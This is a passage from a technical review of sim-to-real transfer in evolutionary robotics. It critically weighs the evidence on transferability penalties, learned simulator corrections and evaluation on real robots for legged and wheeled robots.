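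The best evidence for variation comes from a robot that had to find a tennis ball with its camera and push it towards a goal. Smith (1998), in *Blurred Vision*, reports that controllers that could do this both in simulation and on the robot evolved "only once sufficient unreliability" was included in the simulator. The strength of this evidence depends on how many runs Smith made at each level of unreliability, and on whether the other controllers failed on the robot or never learned the task.

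A later experiment suggests that the T-maze task may not need such wide variation. In *Automatic synthesis of controllers for real robots based on preprogrammed behaviors*, Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen used a maze with two junctions in a row and two lights to remember. Their simulator used samples from real sensors, measured sensor noise and 5% noise on the wheel speeds. They ran the search 30 times and tested the five best controllers 16 times each on an e-puck, a small wheeled robot. The average success rate was 79% in simulation and 81% on the robot. Four controllers transferred well, while the fifth fell from 79% to either 56% or 69% (the paper gives both figures). The experiment shows that controllers can transfer to a robot on a harder version of the task without a minimal simulation. It doesn't test transfer without any remedy, because sampling and noise are remedies too.

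Jakobi could have separated variation from the other two explanations by also evolving controllers in the same T-maze simulator with every feature fixed at one value. The sixty robot trials Jakobi ran on one controller were enough to compare ten controllers evolved with variation and ten without. At four hours each, the twenty evolutionary runs would have taken a little over three days.

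## Evidence on transferability penalties

Minimal simulation requires the designer to know beforehand which parts of the simulator to distrust. A transferability penalty replaces that judgement with measurements on the robot. *The Transferability Approach* (Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, 2013) sets out the method in full and compares it, on a four-legged robot, with the same kind of search without the penalty.

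### How the penalty works

The search scores every controller on three objectives: simulated fitness, predicted disparity and diversity. The diversity objective rewards controllers that behave differently from the others, which keeps the search from settling on one kind of gait too early.

The algorithm ranks one controller above another if the first is at least as good on every one of these objectives and better on at least one. It does not add the objectives into a single number. The population therefore comes to hold a range of compromises, from fast gaits with high predicted disparity to slower gaits with low predicted disparity.

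To predict disparity without using the robot, the algorithm needs a description of each controller's behaviour that the simulator can supply. In their shorter account, Mouret and colleagues used three features of the simulated walk: the distance covered, the average height of the body and the robot's final heading. Suppose the robot has already tried controllers *c*₁ to *c*ₖ, so that their disparities *D*(*c*ᵢ) are known. The predicted disparity of an untested controller *c* is a weighted average of these, called inverse distance weighting. In its usual form,

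predicted *D*(*c*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*D*(*c*ᵢ) / Σ *w*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ = 1/*d*(*c*, *c*ᵢ)²

where *d* is the distance between the features of the two controllers. For example, if a tested gait with disparity 10 lies at distance 1 from the new gait, and another with disparity 2 lies at distance 3, the weights are 1 and 1/9 and the prediction is 9.2.

This formula's predictions always fall between the lowest and highest disparities measured so far, and a gait unlike anything the robot has tried gets a prediction close to the average. The penalty therefore does not specifically steer the search away from a new kind of exploit until the robot has tried an example of it, so it matters which controllers are tested on the robot. Every 20 generations, the algorithm picks the controller in the population that differs most from the others and tests it on the robot. With 40 controllers and 200 generations, a run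 uses about 8,000 simulated tests and eleven robot trials.

At the end of the search, the researcher sets a limit on predicted disparity and takes the controller with the highest simulated fitness within that limit. A high limit allows controllers that exploit simulator errors, while a low one leaves only slow gaits. If the researcher adjusts the limit after watching the chosen gait on the robot, the extra trials should count toward the method's total robot trials.

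The same eleven trials could instead train a model that predicts real fitness directly. Mouret and colleagues expect this to be harder, for much the same reason that repairing the simulator is harder. By contrast, a simple limit on how fast the legs swing might be enough to reject many bad simulations.

### The four-legged robot

The robot had two motors in each leg, and all eight followed the same simple pattern:

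motor angle = 75° × [±*p*₁ − *p*₂ sin(2π*t* − φ)]

The search chose only *p*₁ and *p*₂, both between 0 and 1. *p*₁ sets how far each joint leans from its middle position, in opposite directions for the two diagonal pairs of legs, and *p*₂ sets how widely it swings. The time *t* is in seconds, so every joint swings once a second, and φ puts the lower motor of each leg a quarter of a cycle out of step with the upper one. Fitness was the distance covered in ten seconds, which a motion-capture system measured on the real robot.

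Koos and colleagues made ten runs of each method that searched in simulation. The average distances were:

| Search in simulation | Simulated distance | Real distance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1,294 mm | 411 mm | 68% |
| Fitness and diversity | 1,379 mm | 385 mm | 72% |
| Fitness, diversity and penalty | 906 mm | 848 mm | 6% |

Only three of the ten gaits produced without the transferability penalty transferred to the robot. Gaits produced with the penalty covered an average of 58 mm less on the robot than in simulation. One complete failure among ten gaits of this speed would by itself have produced an average loss of about 90 mm, so probably none of them failed completely, unless others did better on the robot than in simulation.

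The middle row shows a search with added diversity but no penalty, a control that many studies of remedies lack. The full method adds both, so its better gaits might have come from diversity alone. Adding only diversity produced gaits that scored higher in simulation but did no better on the robot. The improvement in real distance therefore came from the penalty and the robot trials that inform it.

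### What the search did with its extra power

Adding diversity increased the average gap between simulated and real distance from 883 mm to 994 mm, while the average real distance went from 411 mm to 385 mm. That 26 mm decrease is too small to be meaningful, since the standard error of the baseline's mean is about 134 mm, but there is no sign that any of the extra distance in simulation carried over to the real robot.

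Koos and colleagues also compared simulated and real scores during the search. The simulated score kept rising, but the real score did not keep up. This is more direct evidence of exploitation than a drop measured at the end. If every gait lost the same share of its distance on the robot, the real score would rise in proportion to the simulated one. It did not, which shows that selection was favouring something the robot could not reproduce.

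The maps of this robot's gaits fit that explanation, since they show a high peak that exists only in simulation. The curve does not entirely rule out ordinary imprecision, which would also cause a growing proportional loss if faster gaits are less stable. But an error that selection had not favoured should sometimes help the robot, and here the average loss was about two thirds.

### How strong the advantage is

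The shorter account reports a t-test with p ≤ 0.006 for the penalty's advantage in real distance, which is hard to reconcile with the averages above. The ten baseline gaits had a standard deviation of 425 mm, so even if every gait produced with the penalty had covered exactly 848 mm, a two-sided t-test would give p = 0.01. The published figure may come from a one-sided test or from a somewhat different set of runs. The longer paper reports weaker results, with p < 0.04 in one case and only p < 0.1 against methods that never used the simulator.

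Those methods did almost as well as the penalty, which is the result that most weakens the case for it. One evolved gaits on the robot itself, testing four controllers in each of five generations, or 20 robot trials in total. The others learned to predict real fitness from a few robot trials, either by inverse distance weighting or by Kriging, a statistical method of interpolation. These fitness predictors were not significantly better than evolution on the robot. Another method took the best gait from simulation and improved it on the robot in ten small steps. The improvement was significant, but the gaits remained much worse than those found with the penalty, presumably because small steps were not enough to leave the wrong region of the search space.

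With only two parameters to choose, twenty trials on the robot already cover much of what it can do. Mouret and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is simple and has many good solutions. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty prevented losses from the simulator, but it gives little evidence that the simulator was worth using. A controller with dozens of parameters would test this better, because a short search on the robot alone should do much worse. The penalty might be affected less, since it predicts disparity from three features of behaviour regardless of the number of parameters. But a more complex controller can also exploit simulator errors in more ways, and three features may not distinguish them all.

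The baseline also got no robot trials for choosing between its gaits. If three in ten baseline gaits transfer, a researcher who runs the baseline search eleven times and tries each result once on the robot has a 98% chance of finding at least one that works. If the three successes all covered one distance and the seven failures all covered another, the published average and standard deviation would put those distances at about 1,030 mm and 150 mm. The real distances surely varied within each group, but a typical successful baseline gait probably carried the robot further than the 848 mm average for gaits found with the penalty.

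So on this robot, picking the best of eleven unprotected gaits could well have beaten the penalty with the same number of robot trials, though it would have required more computing time to run eleven searches instead of one. This would not hold where exploits are more common. If only one unprotected gait in a hundred transferred, eleven trials would have about a one-in-ten chance of finding one that worked, and a method that learns from its failures would have a real advantage.

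Later summaries have made the result look better than it was. In *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*, Cully and Mouret (2016) compare the baseline's 1.29 m in simulation and 0.41 m on the robot with 1.19 m and 1.09 m for the penalty. The baseline figures are averages over ten runs, but the penalty averaged about 0.91 m in simulation and 0.85 m on the robot, so the penalty figures they quote must come from one of its best runs.

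### How well disparity can be predicted

The whole method depends on how well it predicts disparity. Koos and colleagues tested the predictions with a second simulator in place of the robot, because finding any controller's true disparity then takes only computing time. This test can show whether a dozen trials are enough to interpolate between. It is less informative about robots, because two rigid-body simulators tend to leave out the same things and because a simulator can repeat a trial exactly. Disparities measured on a real robot contain chance variation, and inverse distance weighting reproduces each measurement exactly, including that variation.

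Cully and Mouret checked this on a physical robot with six legs and 18 motors. Their search had to find several hundred gaits in a single run, each taking the robot to a different spot within three seconds. Each gait had 24 parameters instead of two. Every 50 generations, the algorithm ran one randomly chosen gait on the robot, for 60 trials in each of five runs. It used the pattern of feet touching the ground to predict how far the real end point would be from the simulated one.

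The researchers then divided the robot's surroundings into 30 areas and tested the gait that the algorithm rated most transferable in each. Across the five runs, the median distance between the simulated and real end points was 13.5 cm. More than half of the gaits ended within 15 cm of the predicted spot and three-quarters within 20 cm. Cully and Mouret consider this reasonable given the robot's size, its loose joints and the accuracy of its position sensing. But the movements were only about 20 to 60 cm long, so the median error was roughly a quarter to two-thirds of the distance travelled. Even among these top-rated gaits, every run produced some that ended very far from the predicted spot, which Cully and Mouret trace to regions where the prediction was wrong.

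More trials on fewer gaits reduced the error. When the search had only one target to reach, the error was 23.4 cm after two robot trials, 15.6 cm after eight, 10.6 cm after fourteen and 4.5 cm after twenty. Longer searches without a penalty usually make a simulator's error worse, so this improvement suggests that the robot trials helped. However, both versions of the search on the robot used the penalty, so the experiment didn't measure how much worse gaits found without it would have been.

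The researchers also ran the search without the penalty on a simulated robot. They judged from the simulated movements that gaits reaching the most difficult spots, such as those close to the robot's sides, mostly relied on simulator inaccuracies to make movements that would be impossible in reality. They did not test those gaits on the physical robot.

### The humanoid and other later uses

Two-legged robots are a harder case than four- or six-legged ones because a small irregularity in their step can make them fall. Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues applied the penalty to DARwIn-OP, a small humanoid, in *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller* (2013). Its controller was a central pattern generator, a set of linked oscillators modelled on the nerve circuits that produce rhythmic movement in animals. The search tuned the oscillators in simulation for several qualities of walking, with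 predicted transferability as a further objective.

According to Cully and Mouret, the penalty had by then produced walking controllers for robots with two, four and six legs, none of which had needed more than 25 trials on the robot. The method is therefore evidently usable on robots much harder to control than the one in the four-legged experiment. However, the humanoid result is little evidence of how often a search without the penalty would have succeeded, and a humanoid gait that barely disturbs the robot's balance may transfer without any penalty.

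Mouret worked on all three projects and on *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013), which used the same prediction to help a damaged six-legged robot avoid gaits that no longer worked. A method's inventors know which features to choose and where to set the limit on disparity, so results from people without that experience would be more informative.

Other researchers have taken up parts of the idea. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020), a review, describes a study of a flapping robot that measured disparity across a range of designs. It also describes a project on robots built from living tissue. That project first discarded designs that failed when noise disturbed their control, then measured how the remaining designs performed in reality and fed the results back into the simulation as constraints.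 Because it combined a noise test with a transferability filter, its successes cannot be credited to either alone. Neither project repeated the comparison on the four-legged robot.

### Penalties in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning methods use similar penalties, but usually apply them at every time step instead of to a whole walk. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, train classifiers to tell simulated movements from real ones, and reduce the reward for any movement recognizable as simulated. A robot that jumped impossibly high would lose reward at the moment of the jump. The method needs recorded movements from the real system to train the classifiers, but not an explicit model of how that system behaves.

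In 2017 Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis proposed that simulators should report how confident they are in each result. One way to do this would be to simulate the same behaviour many times with different friction and other settings, and to treat a wide spread of results as a warning. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use much the same idea to keep robots safe. At each step of training, several copies of the simulator with different physical parameters predict what happens next. The algorithm adds their disagreement to a cost, such as the cost of collisions, that the controller must keep below a fixed budget:

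penalised cost = cost + λ × (sum of the variances of the predicted quantities)

The constant λ sets how cautious the controller has to be. As and colleagues prove that the real robot will stay within its safety budget if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulator's true error. They report that two kinds of physical robot did so, and performed their tasks at least as well as with ordinary domain randomisation. That baseline also used varied simulators, so the difference comes from penalising the disagreement. However, the comparison concerns safety limits, which a controller can break without exploiting simulator errors.

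Unlike the 2013 method, this one uses no robot trials during training, but it can therefore miss errors that all the simulator copies share. The copies' predictions can differ only because of things the designer varies. If no copy models a slipping foot correctly, they may all make the same wrong prediction, whereas a single trial on the robot would reveal the slip.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* examined a related system, in which five neural networks share most of their structure and the training reward falls when their predictions disagree. Over 100 steps, the disagreement correlated strongly with the simulator's errors (rank correlation 0.90) but greatly understated their size. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for an accurate estimate. All of these measurements used simulated data.

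Predictions that rank behaviours well are enough to steer a search away from the worst ones. Applying a fixed limit also requires accurate values, because every controller would pass if the predictions were all twenty times too small. Koos and colleagues use such a limit to choose the final controller, and the safety budget that As and colleagues want to guarantee is another.

### Good behaviour that the simulator gets wrong

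The penalty can count against a good gait even when disparity is predicted perfectly, because disparity measures the simulator's error rather than the robot's performance. Suppose a gait covers 700 mm in simulation but 1,400 mm on the robot, because real feet grip better than simulated ones in that movement. Its disparity is large, so it is penalized just as a gait that covered 1,400 mm in simulation and 700 mm on the robot would be. Its simulated fitness is also mediocre, so it scores poorly on both measures despite being the better gait on the robot. A robot trial would not help, because it would confirm the large disparity and leave the simulated fitness unchanged.

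The four-legged robot suggests how much performance the penalty sacrifices. Mouret and colleagues put the best distance at about 1,500 mm, both in simulation and in reality. The real figure is probably slightly too high, because it comes from a map of 5,500 trials in which the luckiest stand out. Even so, the robot averaged only 848 mm with the penalty, not much more than half that distance. A short search or a strict limit on disparity may explain some of the shortfall, but Mouret and colleagues expected this trade-off because the best real gaits are probably finely tuned and therefore hard to simulate.

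The penalty used by As and colleagues may also, they concede, keep a controller away from behaviour that is safe and rewarding in reality but uncertain in simulation. Cully and Mouret saw a similar effect with their six-legged robot. For a few spots within the robot's reach, the algorithm found no gait that it classed as transferable. They attribute this to the predictor having too little information from the robot trials.

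How much the blind spot matters depends on which gaits the simulator models accurately. The four-legged robot had a region of gaits that covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and in reality, about as far as hand-tuned gaits, so the penalty could steer the search towards good gaits. If a robot's good gaits all depended on slipping or bouncing, and the simulator modelled neither well, the penalty would leave only slow, careful movements to choose from.

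## Evidence on correcting the simulator with robot data

Correcting the simulator could recover the good gaits lost to a transferability penalty. But a corrected simulator still has errors, and the next search can exploit them.

### Competing models of one robot

*Automated Synthesis of Body Schema using Multiple Sensor Modalities* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) fitted simulated bodies to measurements from a physical four-legged robot. The robot held random poses with its knees locked, and the researchers recorded its tilt, which feet touched the ground and the height of its belly. They then used an evolutionary search to look for a simulated body that would come to rest in the same way. When the search had to determine both the lengths of the leg parts and how they were attached, one run in ten got every attachment right after nine poses.

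Later in 2006, the same team let the robot move and had the algorithm choose its actions. The robot had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, and the procedure went as follows:

1. The robot performs a random action and records how its body tilts.
2. A search builds 15 candidate models, each a different simulated arrangement of eight limb parts, that would have produced those readings.
3. A second search looks for the action on which the 15 models disagree most about what the sensors will read.
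4. The robot performs that action, and the first search refits the models to all the readings so far.
5. After 16 such cycles, a third search evolves a gait in the most accurate model.

Disagreement between the models matters because an action helps only if its result can rule some of them out. Suppose three models predict tilts of 4, 5 and 6 degrees for one action, and −10, 0 and 12 degrees for another. The first action would barely distinguish the models, while the second would rule out at least two.

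The team compared this way of choosing actions with two versions of the algorithm that chose them at random. Each version had 30 runs, each with 16 actions and about 250,000 simulated tests. The team then removed part of one of the robot's legs and repeated the comparison, starting from the best model of the intact robot.

| Choice of actions | Runs with the correct body plan | Average model error, intact robot | Average error in the damaged leg's length |
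|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with one fit at the end | 7 of 30 | 9.6 cm | 5.6 cm |
| Random, with a refit after each action | 8 of 30 | 9.7 cm | 4.6 cm |
| Greatest disagreement | 13 of 30 | 7.3 cm | 2.2 cm |

The difference in how often runs found the right body plan could be chance (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.17 against the first random version and 0.28 against the second). The reductions in error are much clearer, at about four standard errors or more in every comparison, so choosing actions by disagreement produces better models. But 17 of the 30 runs still ended with the wrong body plan, even though the robot has only four legs.

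To pick a model for walking, the team took the run whose models agreed with each other most. A robot that doesn't know its own shape has only this agreement to go by, and it was a useful but weak guide (the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.425). The figure of 16 actions also understates how many were needed to get the chosen model, because it counts only one run. If each of the 30 runs used fresh actions, the total was 480.

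### Gaits from the fitted model

The team ran the gait search 30 times in the chosen model and tried all 30 gaits on the robot, along with 30 random actions. Unlike the random actions, the evolved gaits clearly tended to move the robot forward. Predicted and real distances differed somewhat, which the researchers attributed to friction and to symmetrical postures, from which a tiny difference can tip the robot either way. After the damage, a gait evolved in the refitted model again moved the robot forward.

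All thirty gaits came from one model, so they test the modelling method only once. Random actions are also a very weak baseline, since hardly any would make a four-legged robot walk. The comparison shows that the model contained useful information about the robot, but a rough hand-made model might have contained enough too. Testing gaits evolved in a few of the 17 incorrect models would have shown how much the model's accuracy mattered.

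Nothing in the method stops the gait search from exploiting the chosen model's remaining errors. The researchers fitted the models to the robot's measured tilt but scored the gaits by distance travelled, which depends heavily on how the feet grip. The 15 models differed in body shape, so their disagreement could not reveal a shared error such as the wrong friction. The recorded actions, which Bongard (2007) describes as "gentle rocking motions", were also unlike walking.

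Friction is one of the two causes the team gave for the differences in distance, which fits this concern. But a friction error can reduce a gait's distance even if the search didn't exploit it. The 30 random actions could have served as an unoptimised control if the team had also used the model to predict their distances.

The older cycle that Lipson and colleagues describe has the advantage of testing the highest-scoring controller on the robot. If that controller relies on an exploit, it fails, and the next simulator has to reproduce the failure. The cycle can remove exploits one at a time in this way, provided that some setting of the simulator eliminates them. Choosing actions by disagreement gives better data about the body but does not test the winning gait until the end. The 2006 method allows the robot to return to modelling after a gait fails, but the 30 gaits came from the model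 without this correction.

Lipson and colleagues also compared controllers evolved in the original simulator with controllers evolved in the corrected one, a comparison missing from the later experiment. In 50 runs, their algorithm estimated a target robot's sensor delays and the masses of its parts, the delays more reliably than the masses. Controllers from the original simulator made the target robot move about aimlessly, whereas those from the corrected simulator transferred smoothly. But the target was itself a simulation, as Bongard and colleagues say of their earlier work. It therefore differed from the training simulator only in ways the algorithm could correct, which is the most favourable case for this method. A later experiment on a physical six-legged robot compared the 2006 method with a transferability penalty.

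### Back to Reality

Juan Zagal and Javier Ruiz del Solar developed a method called Back to Reality that needs no sensor recordings. Zagal Montealegre and Ruiz del Solar (2007), in *Combining simulation and reality in evolutionary robotics*, adapt the simulator using only the difference between a behaviour's fitness in simulation and its fitness on the robot. The search optimises behaviours in the simulator, the robot tries some of them, and the algorithm adjusts the simulator to bring the two sets of scores closer. It then repeats the cycle with the adjusted simulator. In general form, the adjustment minimises

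Σ |simulated fitness(*c*ᵢ) − real fitness(*c*ᵢ)|

over the behaviours *c*ᵢ that the robot has tried. Each term is the size of the simulator's error for that behaviour, the same quantity that a search inflates when it exploits the simulator. Bongard's team, by contrast, fitted readings that had only an indirect connection with the score.

The drawback is that each robot trial yields a single number, which many different simulators could reproduce. Suppose a gait covers 100 cm in simulation and 60 cm on the robot. Either lowering the simulator's friction or weakening its motors would close the gap. For a gait that needs grip more than strength, the two corrected simulators would make different predictions, and the search could exploit whichever one overestimated the distance. Two errors can also cancel out in the gaits tried so far but not in the next one. More trials narrow the choice of simulators,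 particularly if the robot tries varied behaviours.

Zagal Montealegre and Ruiz del Solar report that a walking gait and a ball kick were both developed successfully for Sony's four-legged AIBO robots and kept transferring to the robot throughout. These skills were harder than avoiding walls, and kicking depends on contact with a second moving object. Two successes on one type of robot show that the correction cycle can work. Attributing them to the correction would require knowing how well gaits and kicks from the original simulator worked on the same robot.

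Like Bongard's method, Back to Reality doesn't penalize controllers for exploiting the current simulator. Instead, it repeatedly tests the search's results on the robot and changes the simulator when it greatly overestimates their performance. This doesn't protect the last search, whose result may rely on an error that no earlier behaviour revealed.

### Corrections learned by neural networks

Both 2006-era methods adjust quantities that somebody put into the simulator. Newer methods keep a standard physics simulator and train a neural network to make up for whatever it gets wrong. If *f* is the simulator, *s* the robot's state, *a* the controller's command and Δ the learned correction, the next state is one of the following:

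- correcting the result: *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + Δ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)
- correcting the command: *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ + Δ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ))

The first option can shift the simulated body without any force acting on it, while the second works through the simulated motors, so the usual physics still limits what can happen. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a third option, which corrects motor torque at every simulator time step rather than once per controller command, and can therefore represent a wider range of corrections.

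*ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) corrected the commands sent to a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The researchers first trained controllers in simulation to imitate human movements, then recorded the real robot performing them. To train a network to correct the commands, they put the simulated robot into a recorded state, applied the recorded command plus the network's correction, and rewarded the network for bringing the robot close to the next recorded state. If the simulated motors are too strong, for example, the network learns to weaken the leg commands, so the simulated robot, like the real one, fails to jump. The researchers then froze the network and trained the controllers further in the corrected simulator. The controllers run on the real robot without the correction.

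Gao and colleagues first compared several corrections using other simulators in place of the robot. In one of these simulators, a network that corrected the simulated result reproduced one-second recordings with an average joint error of 17 mm relative to the body, compared with 23 mm for corrected commands. But on the hardest movements, controllers trained with this network were 190 mm off target on average, compared with 129 mm for corrected commands and 175 mm for no correction. Evidently, a correction can fit the recordings better and still be worse for training. Gao and colleagues attribute the network's poor performance to overfitting.

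The physical test was smaller than planned. It used 100 recordings and corrected only the four ankle joints, because correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recordings, and the violent movements had overheated motors and broken two robots.

In *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used 6.5 minutes of recorded walking to correct the G1's joint commands. The difficulty was starting the simulated robot from the right position. Raising the body by 2 mm in their simulator roughly halves the force on the feet, so a network trained from slightly wrong positions would learn to compensate for the position errors instead of correcting the simulated motors. They therefore trained another network to infer where the simulated feet should be from the robot's own sensors.

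Dai and colleagues replaced the simulator altogether with a network. For each condition, they used about 30 minutes of recordings from 20 different controllers. Their two-legged robot weighs around 19 kg.

| Test on the physical robot | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, a kick | 61 mm average error | 50 mm |
| Gao and colleagues, balancing on one leg | 159 mm average error | 112 mm |
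| Fey and colleagues, running at a commanded 3 m/s | Motors overheated within seconds | 3.13 m/s |
| Dai and colleagues, carrying 15 kg | 0 of 5 trials | 4 of 5 |
| Dai and colleagues, oiled floor | 0 of 5 trials | 5 of 5 |

The uncorrected controllers had all trained with domain randomisation, so these studies compare correction with another remedy. The fairest comparison is in *Contact-UAN*, where the uncorrected controllers trained with extra randomisation of the robot's own properties and the corrected ones trained without it. At speeds up to 2.5 m/s, both ran about equally fast, but the corrected controller used 20% less torque. In a separate test, where the robot had to pull with a set force, the corrected controller's error was 43% lower.

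The result on the oiled floor, five successes out of five against none for the uncorrected controller, is less impressive than it looks. The uncorrected controller had trained with loads of up to 3 kg and much better grip, so both test conditions were outside its training range. Dai and colleagues also tried a controller trained on a wider range, but only in simulation, where it walked on its knees, which they counted as failure. Also in simulation, estimating just the added mass and the friction gave 96% success with the load, almost the same as the learned network's 97%. On the slippery floor, however, the estimated friction was 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, and the resulting controllers never succeeded.

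These robot tests are repeated trials of single controllers, so the p-values one can calculate from Dai and colleagues' results (0.048 and 0.008) don't account for variation between training runs. The controllers in *ASAP* also had additional training after the researchers added the correction. In simulation, Gao and colleagues found that training with random noise on the commands, used for the same purpose as the correction, helped less, but they didn't make this comparison on the robot.

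*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) reports a similar experience with the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. The researchers randomised friction, mass and other properties, but transfer was still difficult until they added a learned model of the robot's motors.

Studies disagree about how well a correction carries over to new tasks. *TAM* (2026) argues that corrections like the one in *ASAP* usually suit only one kind of command, task or set of recordings, and that a new controller may need new data from the robot. The balancing movement in the table is some evidence against this, because the correction was not trained on recordings of it. *Contact-UAN* provides stronger evidence, because a correction trained only on walking helped with running, pulling and jumping.

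### Did correction stop exploits?

*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* (Fey, Margolis and colleagues, 2025) points out that a controller that must imitate a given movement has little room to exploit simulator errors. The tests in *ASAP* would therefore reveal few exploits with or without a correction. Fey, Margolis and colleagues instead wanted a four-legged robot with an arm to throw a ball as far as possible, and they expected a controller rewarded only for distance to exploit the simulator's imperfections. The arm's gears have friction and lag that are hard to model, so the researchers recorded how the joints responded to test signals and random commands, then trained a network to correct the torques.

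With the arm on a fixed base, controllers trained with this correction threw further on the robot than those trained with standard alternatives, and their simulated and real distances differed less. Both results would appear if the correction had removed errors that controllers could exploit, but also if the other simulators had been less accurate for good and bad throws alike.

The jumping test in *Contact-UAN* comes closer to isolating exploitation. The researchers first trained two controllers to imitate a recorded jump, one with the simulator correction and one without, and both transferred to the robot. They then trained each to jump higher. The controller trained without the correction now failed on landing, while the other landed steadily, even when pushed.

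The uncorrected simulator was good enough for training a prescribed jump, and the controller failed only when training allowed any means of gaining extra height. The researchers consider this consistent with exploitation of errors in the simulated motors. However, higher jumps also load the motors more heavily, so the same errors might have mattered more even if training had not exploited them. Scoring the failed controller again with the motor errors corrected, and then enlarged, would help distinguish these explanations.

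### Exploiting the correction itself

A learned correction is most reliable near the recordings it was trained on, and training the controller further moves it away from them. In the clearest example of the errors this can cause, Dai and colleagues trained a version of their network on data from a single controller. The network predicted steady walking for a second controller that collapsed immediately in the reference simulator. Any search that rewarded steady walking would favour controllers like the second one.

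More varied recordings helped a great deal. With the amount of data held constant, controllers trained inside the network achieved a normalised score of 0.15 when the data came from one controller, 0.42 when it came from 50 and 0.90 when it came from 320. The researchers also varied the penalty that discourages the controller from going where the network's predictions disagree. The success rates below are from 500 simulated trials per setting:

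| Training inside the network | Carrying 15 kg | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen penalty, 2-second episodes | 97.0% | 93.6% |
| No penalty | 94.4% | 77.6% |
| Ten times the penalty | 83.4% | 60.4% |
| Chosen penalty, 20-second episodes | 71.4% | 12.6% |

Dai and colleagues conclude that without a sufficient penalty, the controller exploits regions where the network's predictions are uncertain. On the slippery floor, removing the penalty lowered performance by 16 percentage points, but making it ten times stronger lowered performance by 33, so too much caution did more damage than exploitation. Long episodes lowered performance even more. The researchers attribute this to small prediction errors adding up and to the controller having more time to drift into states that the recordings don't cover.

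All of these measurements come from simulation. On the robot, the researchers tried only controllers made with the full method, so the nine successes in ten trials don't show how much the penalty contributed.

Smaller corrections probably give a controller less to exploit. The network in *Contact-UAN* receives only the last 60 milliseconds of joint position errors and speeds, and Gao and colleagues reward their network for keeping its corrections small. They say their method prevents exploitation, but their evidence is that the controllers followed their movements well in a second simulator.

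A more direct check would be to record the final controller on the robot and compare the recording with the corrected simulator's predictions. If the predictions are less accurate than they were for the controllers that supplied the data, and mostly overestimate performance, the final controller is probably exploiting errors in the correction. The researchers could then add the new recording to the data and retrain the correction, as Lipson's cycle did with its simulators.

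## Evidence on evaluating controllers on the robot

*The Open Ant* (2026) describes controllers that earned high rewards in simulation by rapidly jittering the robot's feet, which the physical robot couldn't reproduce. If every score had come from the robot, jittering would never have earned high rewards. But scoring on the robot rules out such exploits only when the entire search runs on hardware. Many groups start in simulation and continue on the robot, or optimise in simulation and test only the finished controllers.

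Testing finished controllers on the robot exposes exploits but doesn't remove them. It improves the result only if researchers discard the controllers that fail or feed the real scores back into the search. Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Software-Hardware Integration in Evolutionary Robotics*, feed the scores back while evolving both robots' bodies and their controllers. Ten simulated populations produce 50 designs each, an automated workshop builds five of the 500, and their real scores help decide which designs seed the next round. Those scores may not predict how the other 495 designs would perform. Buchanan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the reality gap varied from robot to robot and was larger for robots that dragged themselves along than for those that walked.

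### Evolution entirely on a Khepera

Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, ran the whole search on a physical Khepera. The robot drove around a looped corridor 8 to 12 cm wide, attached by a cable to a workstation that ran its neural network. At each step the controller earned

fitness = *V* × (1 − √Δ*v*) × (1 − *i*)

where *V* is the average speed of the two wheels, Δ*v* the difference between their speeds and *i* the reading of the most active proximity sensor, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Fast driving raises the first factor, straight driving the second, and staying away from walls the third. The robot could measure all three itself, so nobody had to watch it.

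Each controller issued 80 commands of 300 milliseconds, which took 24 seconds. The wheels then turned at random speeds for 5 seconds so that the next controller would not start where the last one had got stuck. With 80 controllers, a generation took about 39 minutes, and 100 generations took the 65 hours that Jakobi cites. By about generation 50, after about 4,000 evaluations, the best controllers were close to optimal and drove full laps without touching the walls.

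The published fitness curves average three runs, which took about eight days of driving; ten runs would have taken almost four weeks. The experiment also didn't compare these controllers with ones evolved in simulation. A year later, Jakobi and colleagues evolved similar behaviour for the same model of robot with 1,000 simulated evaluations per run. The experiment shows that a search can work without a simulator, but not that this task required evaluating controllers on the robot.

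Floreano and Mondada stress how well the controllers adapted to the hardware. The best ones never drove faster than 48 mm per second, although the robot could reach 80. At full speed it would have covered 24 mm between sensor readings, and in the narrowest parts of the corridor it had only about 12 mm to spare on each side. Evolution in a simulator with the same corridor and the same delay between readings would probably have produced similarly slow controllers.

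### What harder tasks cost

For their next task, in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada gave the robot a simulated battery that ran down in about 20 seconds and recharged instantly when the robot drove onto a black patch under a lamp. The fitness function rewarded only speed and distance from the walls, so a robot could score reasonably well by spinning on the spot, as the researchers point out. But the battery lasted for 50 commands and a trial for up to 150, so a robot that recharged could score up to about three times as much.

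After 240 generations and ten days, the best controller repeatedly returned to the patch, typically with less than two seconds of charge left. It missed the patch from a few starting positions, mostly by a few millimetres. A repeat run with different initial networks performed about as well after 150 generations.

The researchers simulated the battery because a real one ran for 40 minutes and took 30 to recharge, which would have stretched the experiment to about six years. Their search on a physical robot therefore still included a small simulator. The real charger was still under construction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the controller's finely timed returns would transfer to a real battery.

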